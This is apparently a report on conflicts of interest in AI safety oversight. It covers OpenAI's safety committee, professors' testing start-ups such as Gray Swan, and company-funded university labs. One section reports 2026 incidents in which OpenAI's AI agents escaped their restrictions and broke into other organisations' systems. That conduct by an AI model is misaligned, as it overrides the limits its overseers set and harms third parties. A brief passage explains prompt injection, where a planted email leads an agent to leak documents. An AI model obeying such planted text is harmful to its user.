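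If nobody else had joined or left, the committee now had five members, three of them company directors. The agreements do not set out its voting rules, but if a simple majority decides, those three could release a model over the objections of Kolter and Christiano.

After the restructuring, the Foundation held a stake of about 26% in OpenAI, then worth roughly $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the Foundation to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. A delay that lowered the company's value by 10% would have cost the Foundation about $13 billion on paper. The committee's members know about such losses, though they are not allowed to take them into account.

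### The committee during the incidents of 2026

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped their restrictions and broken into other organisations' computer systems. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report, states that Kolter's committee has the final say over releases such as Astra. It adds that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

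If the committee has the final say, it approved Astra or chose not to stop it. Outsiders do not know what evidence it saw or whether it asked for changes first.

A few weeks later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model, because of safety problems it had found in testing. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that the company also stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. The newspaper attributes these steps to the company. The committee exists to require steps like these, but managers could have taken them and told the committee afterwards.

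The incidents also exposed a limit in the agreements. The agreements are clearest about the committee's power to halt a release, but agents caused the damage while OpenAI was still testing and training them. The committee also oversees safety in model development and can require measures to reduce risk. These could include stopping a training run, but whether the committee can do that may depend on the unpublished 2024 resolution.

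In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, the company accused them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. They responded with an open letter to Kolter's committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to the press and argue that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

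Their account is one side of an employment dispute, but two of the three had worked on the investigation of the agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one of them was the technical contact for the outside investigators. If employees who know about such incidents stop speaking freely, the committee will have less information, whatever documents Kolter has a right to see.

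### Saying no and speaking out

The best argument for putting a professor in charge is that, like Yann LeCun at Meta, he has a tenured post to fall back on if he refuses, which the three researchers OpenAI dismissed did not have. Toner's case also supports the argument. She voted to remove a powerful chief executive and lost her seat, but stayed at CSET and later became its interim executive director.

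Expertise also helps, because someone who has broken the safeguards of language models can ask better questions about a new model's tests than a retired executive can. Other specialists would also notice if he resigned in protest, which gives the company a reason to listen to him.

Tenure protects Kolter's job at Carnegie Mellon but does not protect his post at OpenAI. The agreements name him as the committee's first chair without guaranteeing how long he will stay, and a professor who wants to influence OpenAI has a reason to avoid fights that might end that influence. The committee therefore depends on his willingness to lose the post, which outsiders cannot observe until he acts on it.

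The drawback of the post is clearer. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. As chair, he probably knows more about OpenAI's incidents than almost any other academic, but he is less free to discuss them than a professor without the post.

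Kolter's own research faces a related problem. If his students found a new way around ChatGPT's safeguards, he would have to consider what he owed OpenAI before they published. If they found a flaw in a competitor's model, readers might suspect him of helping his own company. Toner had the opposite problem because she praised a competitor. There is no evidence that Kolter has withheld or altered a paper, but his students might reasonably choose a subject that raises neither question.

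Members of the committee can criticise the industry in general terms. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by what outsiders can verify.

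He published this at the start of his term, when he could not yet have learned anything confidential as a member. The comparison with Kolter will be fairer once there has been an incident during his term. His appointment also limits his work for the US government. Christiano is a senior adviser at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, and while he holds both posts he must stay out of the center's model evaluations and all of its dealings with OpenAI.

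The committee could meet part of Christiano's test without giving away secrets by stating, after each release, whether it had reviewed the model and whether it had asked for changes or a delay. Not For Private Gain asks that the attorneys general require a written record of the committee's reasons at the time of each important decision. The two proposals would work well together, because the public would learn whether the committee had acted and the attorneys general could check its reasons.

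Since November 2026 OpenAI has had another arrangement for outside scrutiny. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and agreed terms for publishing what the organisations find. None of the four is a university, and unlike Kolter's committee they cannot stop a release.

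### Academics on other companies' oversight bodies

Other companies have given academics less power over AI models. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. The first trustees came from charities and research organisations rather than university faculties. Christiano was one of them until 2024, so he has served on the oversight bodies of two competitors.

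In March 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI with several academics, including the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath. Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, turned down his place. Google employees protested against another member, the president of a conservative think tank, and the company closed the council about a week after announcing it. The council could only give advice, so Google lost little by ending it.

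Meta's Oversight Board, which includes several law professors, has more authority, but over content moderation rather than the release of AI models. It decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta has promised to follow those rulings. Unlike Kolter's committee, it publishes its decisions with reasons, so other scholars can examine how its professors used their power.

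## Professors who own safety start-ups: Gray Swan AI and Virtue AI

Zico Kolter co-founded the start-up Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models and sells protection against their misuse. Professors from Illinois, Berkeley and Stanford founded a similar company, Virtue AI, in 2024. The income of such companies depends on how much others will pay for AI safety, and their customers include frontier labs whose models the professors study.

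### How a professor comes to own shares

Founders usually get their shares for almost nothing when a company starts, and earn the right to keep them by staying for several years. The university may get shares too. It normally owns the patents on inventions its staff make in its laboratories, and may accept shares as part of the price when a start-up licenses one. Many universities pass some of their licence income on to the inventor, so a professor can profit both as the inventor and as an owner of the company. Some AI start-ups need no licence because their founders have already published the methods.

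A professor who did not found the company can become an adviser, usually for a much smaller stake than a founder's, often well under 1%. A consulting contract may pay in cash, shares or both.

Even a small stake can become valuable in a funding round, when investors buy newly issued shares. Suppose a professor owns 500,000 of a start-up's 10 million shares, and early investors paid $1 a share. The company then raises $40 million by selling 2.5 million new shares at $16 each.

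| | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | 10 million | 12.5 million |
| Price per share | $1 | $16 |
| Value of the company | $10 million | $200 million |
| Professor's part of the company | 5% | 4% |
| Value of the professor's stake | $500,000 | $8 million |

The professor owns a smaller part of the company, but the stake is worth 16 times as much on paper. The professor usually cannot sell it yet. Investors often have the right to be repaid first if someone buys the company, so a sale for $40 million or less could leave the professor with nothing. Until there is a sale or a stock market listing, the professor has a strong reason to want the company to keep growing.

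### From a Carnegie Mellon laboratory to a company

Gray Swan grew out of research by Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, who have worked together at Carnegie Mellon for more than a decade on how attackers can make AI systems misbehave. Their team's 2023 attack on chatbots' safeguards got ChatGPT to produce insults and bomb recipes. According to The Bradford Era (2024), Kolter said at the time that "you can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing," an argument for independent research that also described a business opportunity.

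Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, with Fredrikson as chief executive. In May 2026 it raised $40 million in a round led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. The company's announcement of the round, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), describes three products. Shade automatically attacks a model to find its weak points before release. Cygnal monitors AI systems in use and blocks dangerous behaviour. Arena is a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models, and Gray Swan trains the other two products on records of their attacks. The company claims more than 20 customers. Snowflake, a data company that has built Cygnal into its own products, also invested.

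Kolter co-founded the company. Link calls him its chief scientist, while he describes himself on his website as its chief technical adviser, which sounds further from the business.

### Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

Another co-founder, Dan Hendrycks, runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and campaigns on the dangers of AI. He is not a professor, but he gave up his shares over a conflict of interest that professors with start-ups can also face.

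In 2024 the centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety precautions and undergo outside audits. Hendrycks defended the bill online and testified for it on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan launched.

Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market he was helping to create. It said that the lobbying arm had all but written the bill, that the bill would make developers hire auditors, and that the audits would need the kind of test results that Shade produces. It added that customers and regulators might prefer a company whose co-founder had helped to draft the law, and that Hendrycks would also gain power over what the industry counted as a safe model if Gray Swan's tests became the standard.

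The first step is open to dispute. Nathan Calvin, then the lobbying arm's senior policy counsel, said it had given technical advice but that state senator Scott Wiener and his staff had made the final decisions about the bill.

Hendrycks answered the rest of the charge by saying that the bill called for audits like those of the accounting firm PwC, which would check whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the audits and that he had no part in any such work. Pirate Wires argued that this missed the point, because even such an auditor needs data that a tool like Shade would collect. The site was right that a law requiring developers to document their safety measures would probably increase sales of testing tools, whoever carried out the audits.

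On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on the bill and would not design products to meet its audit requirements. It also said that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The blog Astral Codex Ten estimates that he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity. The blog supported the bill and drew on anonymous sources in the campaign for it, so the estimate may be too high, but even a fraction of that amount would be a large sum.

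Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Gray Swan has since grown quickly without the law, though the law might have brought it more customers.

Hendrycks has taken other advisory posts without equity. He advised Elon Musk's company xAI for $1 a year, and told TIME he did so to avoid conflicts of interest. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quotes him joking that it paid him twelve times as much, "namely $12 a year instead of $1", and notes that Scale gained an adviser with connections throughout the industry. Refusing shares removes an adviser's financial reason to favour the company, but the two remain connected, and the company can benefit from the adviser's reputation for a token salary.

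Opponents of the bill had financial interests too. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, wrote an article in Fortune arguing that the bill would harm open-source AI, and members of Congress cited her. According to a news report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, neither the article nor the members' statements mentioned her billion-dollar AI start-up. One of its investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill.

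### Tests for a company whose board Kolter sits on

OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment two weeks after Gray Swan announced Hendrycks's decision. Kolter now chairs the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, so it matters whether OpenAI pays Gray Swan, which he co-founded.

Gray Swan very probably sells to AI labs. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, a public conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, Kolter said that AI labs were the market for Gray Swan's assessment tools and that big labs put their models on Arena. Link names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as users of Gray Swan's platform, and quotes an investor who describes frontier labs as its customers. Labs use documents called system cards to report the tests and known risks of new models, and Link counts 11 recent ones that cite Gray Swan, including some from these three labs.

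Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* adds Amazon and Google DeepMind to the list of labs that use Gray Swan, and claims that Gray Swan was the only outside security partner named in the system card for Anthropic's Mythos model. Kolter, Gray Swan and its investors all gain if buyers believe that the labs trust the company. A citation in a system card is also weak evidence of payment, since a lab can sometimes use another organisation's benchmark for free. But Gray Swan has publicly named its users, and any of them could contradict it. None of these accounts gives the amount OpenAI pays.

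If OpenAI is a customer, Kolter has a conflict of interest whatever he decides. Approving a model quickly might please the OpenAI managers who buy Gray Swan's tests, while asking for more testing might bring Gray Swan more work. He may also have to judge test results that his own company produced. This does not mean that he has decided anything for the wrong reason. OpenAI wanted him because of his expertise in such tests.

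Kolter's work with OpenAI's competitors raises a separate problem. Gray Swan has access to some labs' models before release, so its staff may learn of weaknesses in a competitor's unreleased model. Kolter would have to keep that information from OpenAI, even if it was relevant to a risk his committee was considering.

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means staying out of the decision. When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment, it named his role at Gray Swan but gave no recusal rule. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation published an announcement that named Kolter as chair and included a recusal note for Paul Christiano, covering his government job, but none for Kolter. OpenAI may have a private rule for him, since its agreement with California calls for strong conflict-of-interest policies, but outsiders cannot tell whether he steps aside when the committee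 discusses Gray Swan's results.

Under a strict rule, Kolter would have to miss the discussions in which his knowledge was most useful if Gray Swan tested most of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could instead disclose what it pays Gray Swan and have another organisation repeat any test the committee relies on. Kolter could also give up any shares he still holds, as Hendrycks did, and keep advising Gray Swan. This would remove the financial conflict, though he would still be judging his colleagues' work. Madrona mentions Kolter's OpenAI seat twice in explaining why it invested, so the appointment may already have helped raise the value of Gray Swan's shares.

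### Virtue AI and the move to Meta

Bo Li, Dawn Song, Sanmi Koyejo and Carlos Guestrin founded Virtue AI to protect companies that use AI. According to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025), it offered automated attacks that look for weaknesses, filters that stop an AI tool from breaking a customer's policies or the law, and similar controls for AI agents. Its customers were therefore probably mostly businesses that use AI, and it depended less obviously on AI labs than Gray Swan did.

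Lightspeed Venture Partners and Walden Catalyst Ventures led the $30 million investment, according to a company announcement published by Business Wire in April 2025. Enterprise Security Tech lists Chris Ré of Stanford among the other investors, so at least three Stanford professors had a stake in the company. A university that asks colleagues to judge a founder's conflict of interest should check that they have not invested in the company themselves.

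Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (25 June 2026) cited an internal Meta post in reporting that Meta was hiring three Virtue AI founders and other members of the team. 张 (Zhang) dates Li's and Koyejo's moves to July. The table combines these reports with the positions listed in Lightspeed's *Virtue AI*.

| Founder | University | Post at Virtue AI | Reported move |
|---|---|---|---|
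| Bo Li | Illinois | Chief executive | Meta, under Nat Friedman |
| Dawn Song | Berkeley | Board director | Meta, under Nat Friedman |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Chief responsible AI officer | Meta, under Rob Fergus |
| Carlos Guestrin | Stanford | Chief scientist | None reported |

Friedman is an executive in Meta's superintelligence division, and Fergus heads its fundamental research laboratory. Koyejo may find it easier than Li or Song to continue academic work, though this is a guess based on the reporting lines. Zhang reports that it was unclear whether Koyejo would keep teaching at Stanford or go on full leave.

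Meta hired the team without buying the company. The deal resembles Amazon's with Covariant, except that Amazon also took a licence. Meta did not disclose its terms, so outsiders do not know whether Virtue AI's investors got their money back or what the founders received for their shares. Lightspeed's website still lists Virtue AI as a private company with all four founders in their old posts. Three of them have reportedly gone to Meta, so the page is probably out of date and is poor evidence that the company is still operating normally.

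As owners of Virtue AI, the three professors had a general interest in persuading businesses to buy protection, but no single lab employed them. They now work for Meta, which competes with the makers of other models they might test. Li and Song in particular were well placed to give outside advice on the security of AI agents, the area Meta said it wanted to strengthen by hiring them.

In their conversation, Shlegeris had asked Kolter whether labs would eventually do all such work themselves instead of trusting an outside company. Kolter replied that the labs would want to make their own products robust in-house, but that other businesses needed protection suited to their own uses. The Virtue AI hires fit his prediction about the labs and show that a lab can bring expertise in-house by hiring the people who sell it.

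### When selling tests serves safety

Selling tests is most likely to serve safety when missed flaws hurt the buyer. Kolter's example is prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions that trick an AI agent into acting against its user. A malicious email, for example, could trick an agent into sending private documents to a stranger. Kolter said companies wanted to fix this because nobody would use an agent that occasionally published their financial records. Once attackers find such flaws, a tester who missed them will lose customers.

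Buyers have less reason to pay for testing against other dangers. If someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the tester's customers. Kolter treats deliberate misuse of AI as a second stage of risk and loss of human control over AI as a third. He said that he did little academic work on loss of control, and that people were probably investing a little less in that problem than in misuse.

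Kolter had studied attacks on AI systems for years before founding Gray Swan, so the company did not cause his choice of subject. But it can now raise tens of millions of dollars for work on attacks, while someone who studies loss of control has fewer customers to sell to. This could produce something like industrial selection without any company intending it, as money and students go to the subjects that make good products.

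Customers also have their own ideas of what "safe" means. Kolter said, for instance, that a company might not want its customer service chatbot to write computer code. Blocking such requests is useful but does little to protect the public. A start-up could earn most of its money from this kind of control and still call itself an AI safety company.

When a lab pays for a test of its own model, it wants to find flaws before attackers do, but it also wants a system card that reassures customers and regulators. There are few frontier labs, so each is an important customer. If the five that Madrona names paid equal amounts, losing one would cost Gray Swan a fifth of its income from them. Labs could also choose testers whose methods tend to produce mild results, an effect known as industrial selection. There is no evidence that Gray Swan has softened a finding, and it could lose its other customers'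 trust if it did.

Selling to businesses creates a temptation to exaggerate. Both companies developed products to find weaknesses and products to guard against them, so they had reason to emphasise the weaknesses their own products could block. Link writes that "every AI deployment is an open attack surface until proven otherwise", which may be sensible caution but is also a sales pitch. A professor's paper on a new attack can also bring in customers. Still, people who know how attacks work are well placed to build defences, which is a good reason to do both jobs. Other researchers can check for exaggeration only if the professor publishes the method instead of keeping it as a trade secret.

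The incentive becomes a policy problem when a professor helps write a rule. A law that requires competent outside testing benefits every testing company, while one that specifies a method benefits whoever sells it. Madrona hopes that Gray Swan will set the standard for securing every AI agent in use. A professor with shares in a testing company can still give useful advice on such a law, but officials should know about the shares and get a second opinion on any clause that favours the company's method.

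Critics now make a similar charge against the labs. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many people's views on AI safety were sincerely held but that commercial interests also mattered. The large American labs face cheaper competitors that publish their models' weights, and strict rules might hold those competitors back. As with Hendrycks, the fact that someone would profit from a rule does not show that the rule is bad.

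Testers can reduce doubt about their findings by publishing their terms of work. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, agreed to in November 2026. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

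The terms still leave OpenAI some control. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A professor's testing company could publish similar terms for each lab it works with, along with the price.

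## University labs paid for by companies: MIT–IBM, Berkeley's research commons and Facebook's ethics institute in Munich

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI covered a single four-month assessment, but a company that pays for a university laboratory may agree terms that cover hundreds of professors and students for a decade. IBM has funded a joint laboratory with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 2017. In 2019 a group of technology companies joined a new research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, and Facebook paid for an institute on the ethics of AI at the Technical University of Munich.

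### IBM's laboratory at MIT

IBM planned to spend $240 million over ten years on the MIT–IBM Watson AI Lab. According to MIT News' *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence*, the money would support scientists from both IBM and MIT, so the university did not receive all of it. The scientists would work on campus and in IBM's research building nearby. El Español's *Dentro del laboratorio de IBM en el MIT* (2026) reports that IBM has since added to the original sum.

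MIT and IBM share control of the lab, and each supplies a chair and a director. Anantha Chandrakasan negotiated the agreement as MIT's dean of engineering and became the lab's first MIT chair. He still holds that position and is now also MIT's provost, its most senior academic officer. A professor might find it awkward to complain about the lab, since a provost often settles such complaints.

In *3Q*, a 2017 MIT News interview, Chandrakasan said that the lab would pursue "jointly defined projects". The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Call for Proposals* (2026) requires each project to have one lead researcher from MIT and one from IBM, and nobody from outside the two institutions can take part. The leads write a five-page plan for a year's work, with milestones and deliverables, and normally ask for $150,000 to $300,000. Funded teams must help review proposals, so professors have some say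 in which projects are chosen. MIT treats the awards as sponsored research and charges full overhead.

This procedure lets IBM shape the choice of topics without vetoing anything. A professor who wants to study flaws in IBM's software must find an IBM researcher willing to co-lead the project. Some would agree, because IBM wants to fix those flaws, but fewer might want to spend a year on a question that could only embarrass the company. Projects without an IBM partner never reach the reviewers, and outsiders don't see them.

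The lab's research areas have also changed. In 2017 one of its four areas was "shared prosperity", which covered the effect of AI on the economy and ways to make AI systems behave ethically. For the next stage, IBM (2026) announced three areas, which are AI, algorithms and quantum computing. A professor can still propose work on the economic effects of AI under the AI heading, but the subject no longer has its own area.

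IBM staff told El Español that they did not want to tell universities how to do research. They said MIT valued them for bringing real problems from business, which led professors to questions they would not otherwise have considered. This is a benefit of such partnerships, but working on these questions also takes up time the professors could have spent on ones no business would ask.

When the MIT–IBM lab opened, the technology news site CIOL reported that MIT and IBM would jointly own its inventions and that IBM would have an option to use them in its products. Inside Philanthropy's *Big Names, Big Funding* gave the same terms, citing another news site, but said the arrangement was not completely clear. The two reports may share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

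MIT promised in 2017 that scientists at the MIT–IBM lab would publish their work. By 2026 they had produced more than 1,500 peer-reviewed articles and 61 patent disclosures, or about 25 articles for each disclosure, according to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*. The lab had funded over 210 projects and more than 500 students and postdocs, and its industry members had put 54 of its innovations to use. David Cox, IBM's director of the lab, says in MIT's *Creating AI that matters* that the lab's effect on IBM's development of language models "cannot be overstated".

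These totals do not show how many of the projects concerned safety, but some did. *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment* (Hinkel, 2026) describes two of the doctoral students involved. The lab funded Irene Ko's research on trustworthy AI from her first day at MIT, and her supervisor and an IBM scientist helped set its direction. Zhang-Wei Hong worked on curiosity-driven exploration, which encourages a program to try unfamiliar things. Researchers can use such a program to generate varied tests that might make a language model misbehave.

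Ko and Hong both now work for IBM. Hinkel writes for the lab and chose people who had done well there, so Ko and Hong's satisfaction is weak evidence about its other students. But their careers show that, besides papers, IBM gets the chance to work with a student for four or five years before deciding whether to offer a job.

Jacob Andreas, an MIT professor, used the MIT–IBM lab's computing power for several years of work on calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right, so its users know when to doubt it. His colleague Yoon Kim told MIT AeroAstro that the lab's computing and intellectual support had been "completely transformative" for his research. Both professors needed computing power, which a government could also have provided, and neither needed access to a secret model.

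IBM concentrates on smaller models for businesses, so much of the MIT–IBM lab's safety research does not directly evaluate IBM's own products. An MIT professor funded by IBM can criticise the largest chatbots without offending IBM, which does not make them, although IBM may welcome criticism of its competitors. The conflict of interest would be much greater if a frontier lab paid for the same work.

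In April 2026 MIT and IBM renamed their lab the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab and added quantum computing to its work. IBM Research's *Building the future of computing, together* reports a new ten-year agreement. IBM said its spending would rise but did not tell El Español by how much. The lab planned to start its first projects under the new name on 1 September.

### Berkeley's Open Research Commons

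In June 2019, Berkeley's AI laboratory, Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR), started the BAIR Open Research Commons to work with several companies at once. Facebook AI (2019) listed Amazon, Facebook, Google, Samsung and Wave Computing as members. Microsoft Research is also a partner, and the AI company Clarifai joined later.

Under the agreement, researchers from the companies work with Berkeley's faculty and students on campus. The companies also sit on an advisory board, according to Fierce Electronics' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*, and the results are open to members and other AI researchers worldwide.

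This rule protects independence because no member can buy a private result. If a joint project at Berkeley finds a weakness in a common type of model, Google cannot pay to keep the finding from Amazon or the public. Having several members also helps, because if one left in anger over a paper, the programme would lose only part of its company money, whereas the MIT lab would lose all of it if IBM left.

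Having several funders protects a laboratory's independence less when they all want the same thing. All the members of the commons sell or use AI, and they would probably all rather pay for better models than for a study of whether companies should release them so quickly. If every company on an advisory board gives similar advice, the board could narrow a laboratory's topics as much as a single company would.

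Some of Berkeley's professors also had personal ties to the member companies. Facebook employed Jitendra Malik and supported his university colleagues. Anca Dragan, who praised Microsoft Research for its interest in responsible AI, took a job at Google DeepMind. A rule requiring open results does not address these ties, because it covers only what the laboratory does with its findings.

### What Stanford sells, and for how much

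Stanford's affiliate programmes give an idea of what companies pay for contact with a university and how much influence over research comes with it. The Stanford Center for AI Safety has three levels of membership.

| Level | Yearly fee | Contact with the centre | Part in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | $50,000 | Talks, an annual summit, a displayed logo | None listed |
| Associate | $150,000 | The same, with student recruitment and yearly meetings with faculty | Engagement with one research theme |
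| Strategic | $300,000 | The same, with more frequent faculty meetings | Engagement with two themes and several research groups; support for named research or a named scholar |

The centre shares its results with the public, so members pay mainly for meetings with professors, early contact with students they might hire, and some part in the research. The cheapest membership level costs $50,000, probably less than the yearly cost of one doctoral student, and includes no part in the research.

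Other Stanford programmes set different limits on companies' influence. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Corporate Affiliate Program* costs $50,000 a year. A member can give more and ask for the extra money to go to a particular field or named professor, but the programme's director decides how to use it. This term is useful because it makes the member's preference a request rather than an instruction, though the director still knows who asked and may want the company to renew.

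Members have more control at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Under the *HAI Founding Members Program* (2025), a company pays $5 million a year for three years, which creates a yearly fund of $1,155,000 for research and other activities that match its priorities. About 23% of the fee therefore funds work the company helps shape. The rest is less closely tied to its wishes, which allows more independence than most sponsored research does.

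The strongest formal influence by companies is outside AI research. According to The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies*, a top-level member of the university's Natural Gas Initiative paid $250,000 a year and held a permanent seat on a board that helped set research priorities and recommend projects for funding. If an AI safety centre adopted the same rule, a frontier lab could help decide which of its own risks the centre examined.

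### Facebook's institute in Munich

In January 2019, Facebook announced its support for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). TUM's announcement gave the sum as 6.5 million euros. The Jakarta Post (2019) described it as an initial grant of $7.5 million over five years, an average of $1.5 million a year. IBM's plan for MIT averaged $24 million a year.

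Facebook's funding was smaller but raised a harder question, because the company's own products were obvious subjects for an institute meant to study the safety, fairness, privacy and transparency of AI. An ethicist who ignored Facebook would leave out one of the most important cases. Times Higher Education pointed to the secrecy of the algorithm behind Facebook's news feed and to accusations that the company had helped to spread genocidal propaganda in Myanmar.

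TUM called Facebook's money a "financial gift" and placed the institute inside its existing Munich Center for Technology in Society. The director, Christoph Lütge, already held an endowed chair in business ethics, so his post did not depend on Facebook, but the researchers he hired with the company's money had less protection.

Facebook (2019) called the institute independent, but also looked forward to offering an "industry perspective" on research proposals to make them "more actionable and impactful". This arrangement would probably meet the University of California's test for a gift, which requires the giver to keep no control of the money, if the institute were free to ignore the advice. But Facebook would still see research questions before the work began. A researcher who proposed to study how Facebook's news feed spreads false stories could expect comments from the people who run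 it, and might choose another topic to avoid them.

Lütge told Times Higher Education that there were "clear statements" on paper. Written terms are better than an informal understanding because later managers at either institution can be held to them. Outsiders can rely on those terms only if they can read them. The most important are whether the company has any say in appointing or replacing the director and when it can stop paying.

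The payment schedule determines how much the institute could lose by offending its funder. Suppose a company promises $7.5 million in five equal yearly payments and can stop at any time. After the first payment, the institute still has $6 million to lose. After the fourth, it has $1.5 million to lose, plus any chance of renewal. If the company paid everything at the start, the institute could lose only the chance of renewal. A contract that let the company stop only for a stated reason, such as misuse of the money, would give nearly the same protection without requiring payment in advance.

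The five years from the announcement ended in early 2024. Facebook had called the grant "initial", which left open the possibility of more, and an institute that hopes for more money has a reason to be careful in the grant's last year as well as its first.

### Terms on publication, patents and topics

A fixed limit on the sponsor's review gives a university the firmest protection, because nobody has to decide whether the sponsor's objections are reasonable. Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) rejects terms that make publication depend on a sponsor's approval. Sponsors get up to 30 days, and another 30 if necessary, to check a manuscript for patentable material, confidential information or use of their name, after which Harvard lets publication proceed.

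MIT's *14.1 Research Policy and Research Support* likewise refuses restrictive clauses that would harm its research environment, except in rare cases. These rules have two gaps for safety research. Sixty days can be a long time to wait when a researcher has found a flaw in a model that thousands of people will start using within a week. The rules also cover only the university's contracts, and a professor who works part-time for a company signs a personal contract that may require the company's approval to publish.

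Patent terms seldom affect whether the public learns of a problem, but they can affect who benefits from a fix. According to MIT CSAIL's *Intellectual Property and Sponsored Research*, sponsors get licences to the agreed deliverables, but not to student theses or journal articles. MIT cannot promise a sponsor a fixed royalty in advance, because US tax rules require a fair market price when the patent becomes available. A sponsor can seek an exclusive licence to an invention made solely by MIT researchers.

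Exclusive licences are ordinary for most inventions, but one for a safety method could do harm. If a professor found a way to stop language models from helping people make weapons, the public would want every developer to use it, but a sponsor with an exclusive licence could prevent that or charge heavily for it. A university could avoid the problem by offering only non-exclusive licences for safety inventions, though some sponsors would then pay less.

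Contracts protect researchers' choice of topic least. Stanford's rule that a director decides how to spend extra money helps, and Berkeley's open results let other scientists check the work its companies paid for, but neither policy makes a company fund a question it dislikes. Publication clauses can't help a study that never starts, and companies can usually decline to renew without giving a reason.

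A university could ask that part of each agreement fund projects that don't need a company partner. At MIT, 10% of the original annual average would have been $2.4 million, enough for at least eight projects of the size the lab now funds. The university could distribute the money by review or by lottery among sound proposals, the method Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest for public funds. IBM might accept this, since it would keep its partners on the other 90%.

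### Joan Donovan's complaint against Harvard

All these terms are written for cases where the company pays for the research in dispute. But Joan Donovan alleged in her complaint that a gift to her university had affected her work.

Donovan studied media manipulation and misinformation on social media, and often criticized Facebook. The Technology and Social Change Research Project, which she directed at Harvard's Kennedy School, began in 2019 and closed at the end of August 2023, according to Quartz. On 4 December 2023 she filed a complaint with the Massachusetts attorney general and the US Department of Education. She claimed that Harvard had gutted the project after a $500 million donation in late 2021 from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the foundation of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan (GBH News, 2023). She also wanted Harvard's general counsel to investigate "inappropriate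 influence" (Fortune, 2023).

The donation came shortly after the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed. Donovan had helped Harvard archive and publish them, which gave the company a plausible reason to dislike her work.

Harvard denied the allegation. It said, according to Entrepreneur, that Donovan was a staff member, not a faculty member, and that the professor who had led the project had left. The school said it tried to find another professor with the time and interest to lead the project, and when that failed, gave it more than a year to wind down. Harvard also said that it had not fired Donovan and that most of her team had stayed at the school in new jobs. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a spokesman for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative said the initiative had "no involvement in Dr. Donovan's departure".

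If Harvard gave the project more than a year to close by August 2023, it must have decided to end it by the summer of 2022, within a year of the donation. Donovan's theory predicts that timing, but a professor's departure could have led to the same dates by coincidence. The school's emails from those months would be stronger evidence, as would a record of how it had treated other projects whose faculty leaders had left. If it had usually kept those projects going, Harvard's explanation would look weaker.

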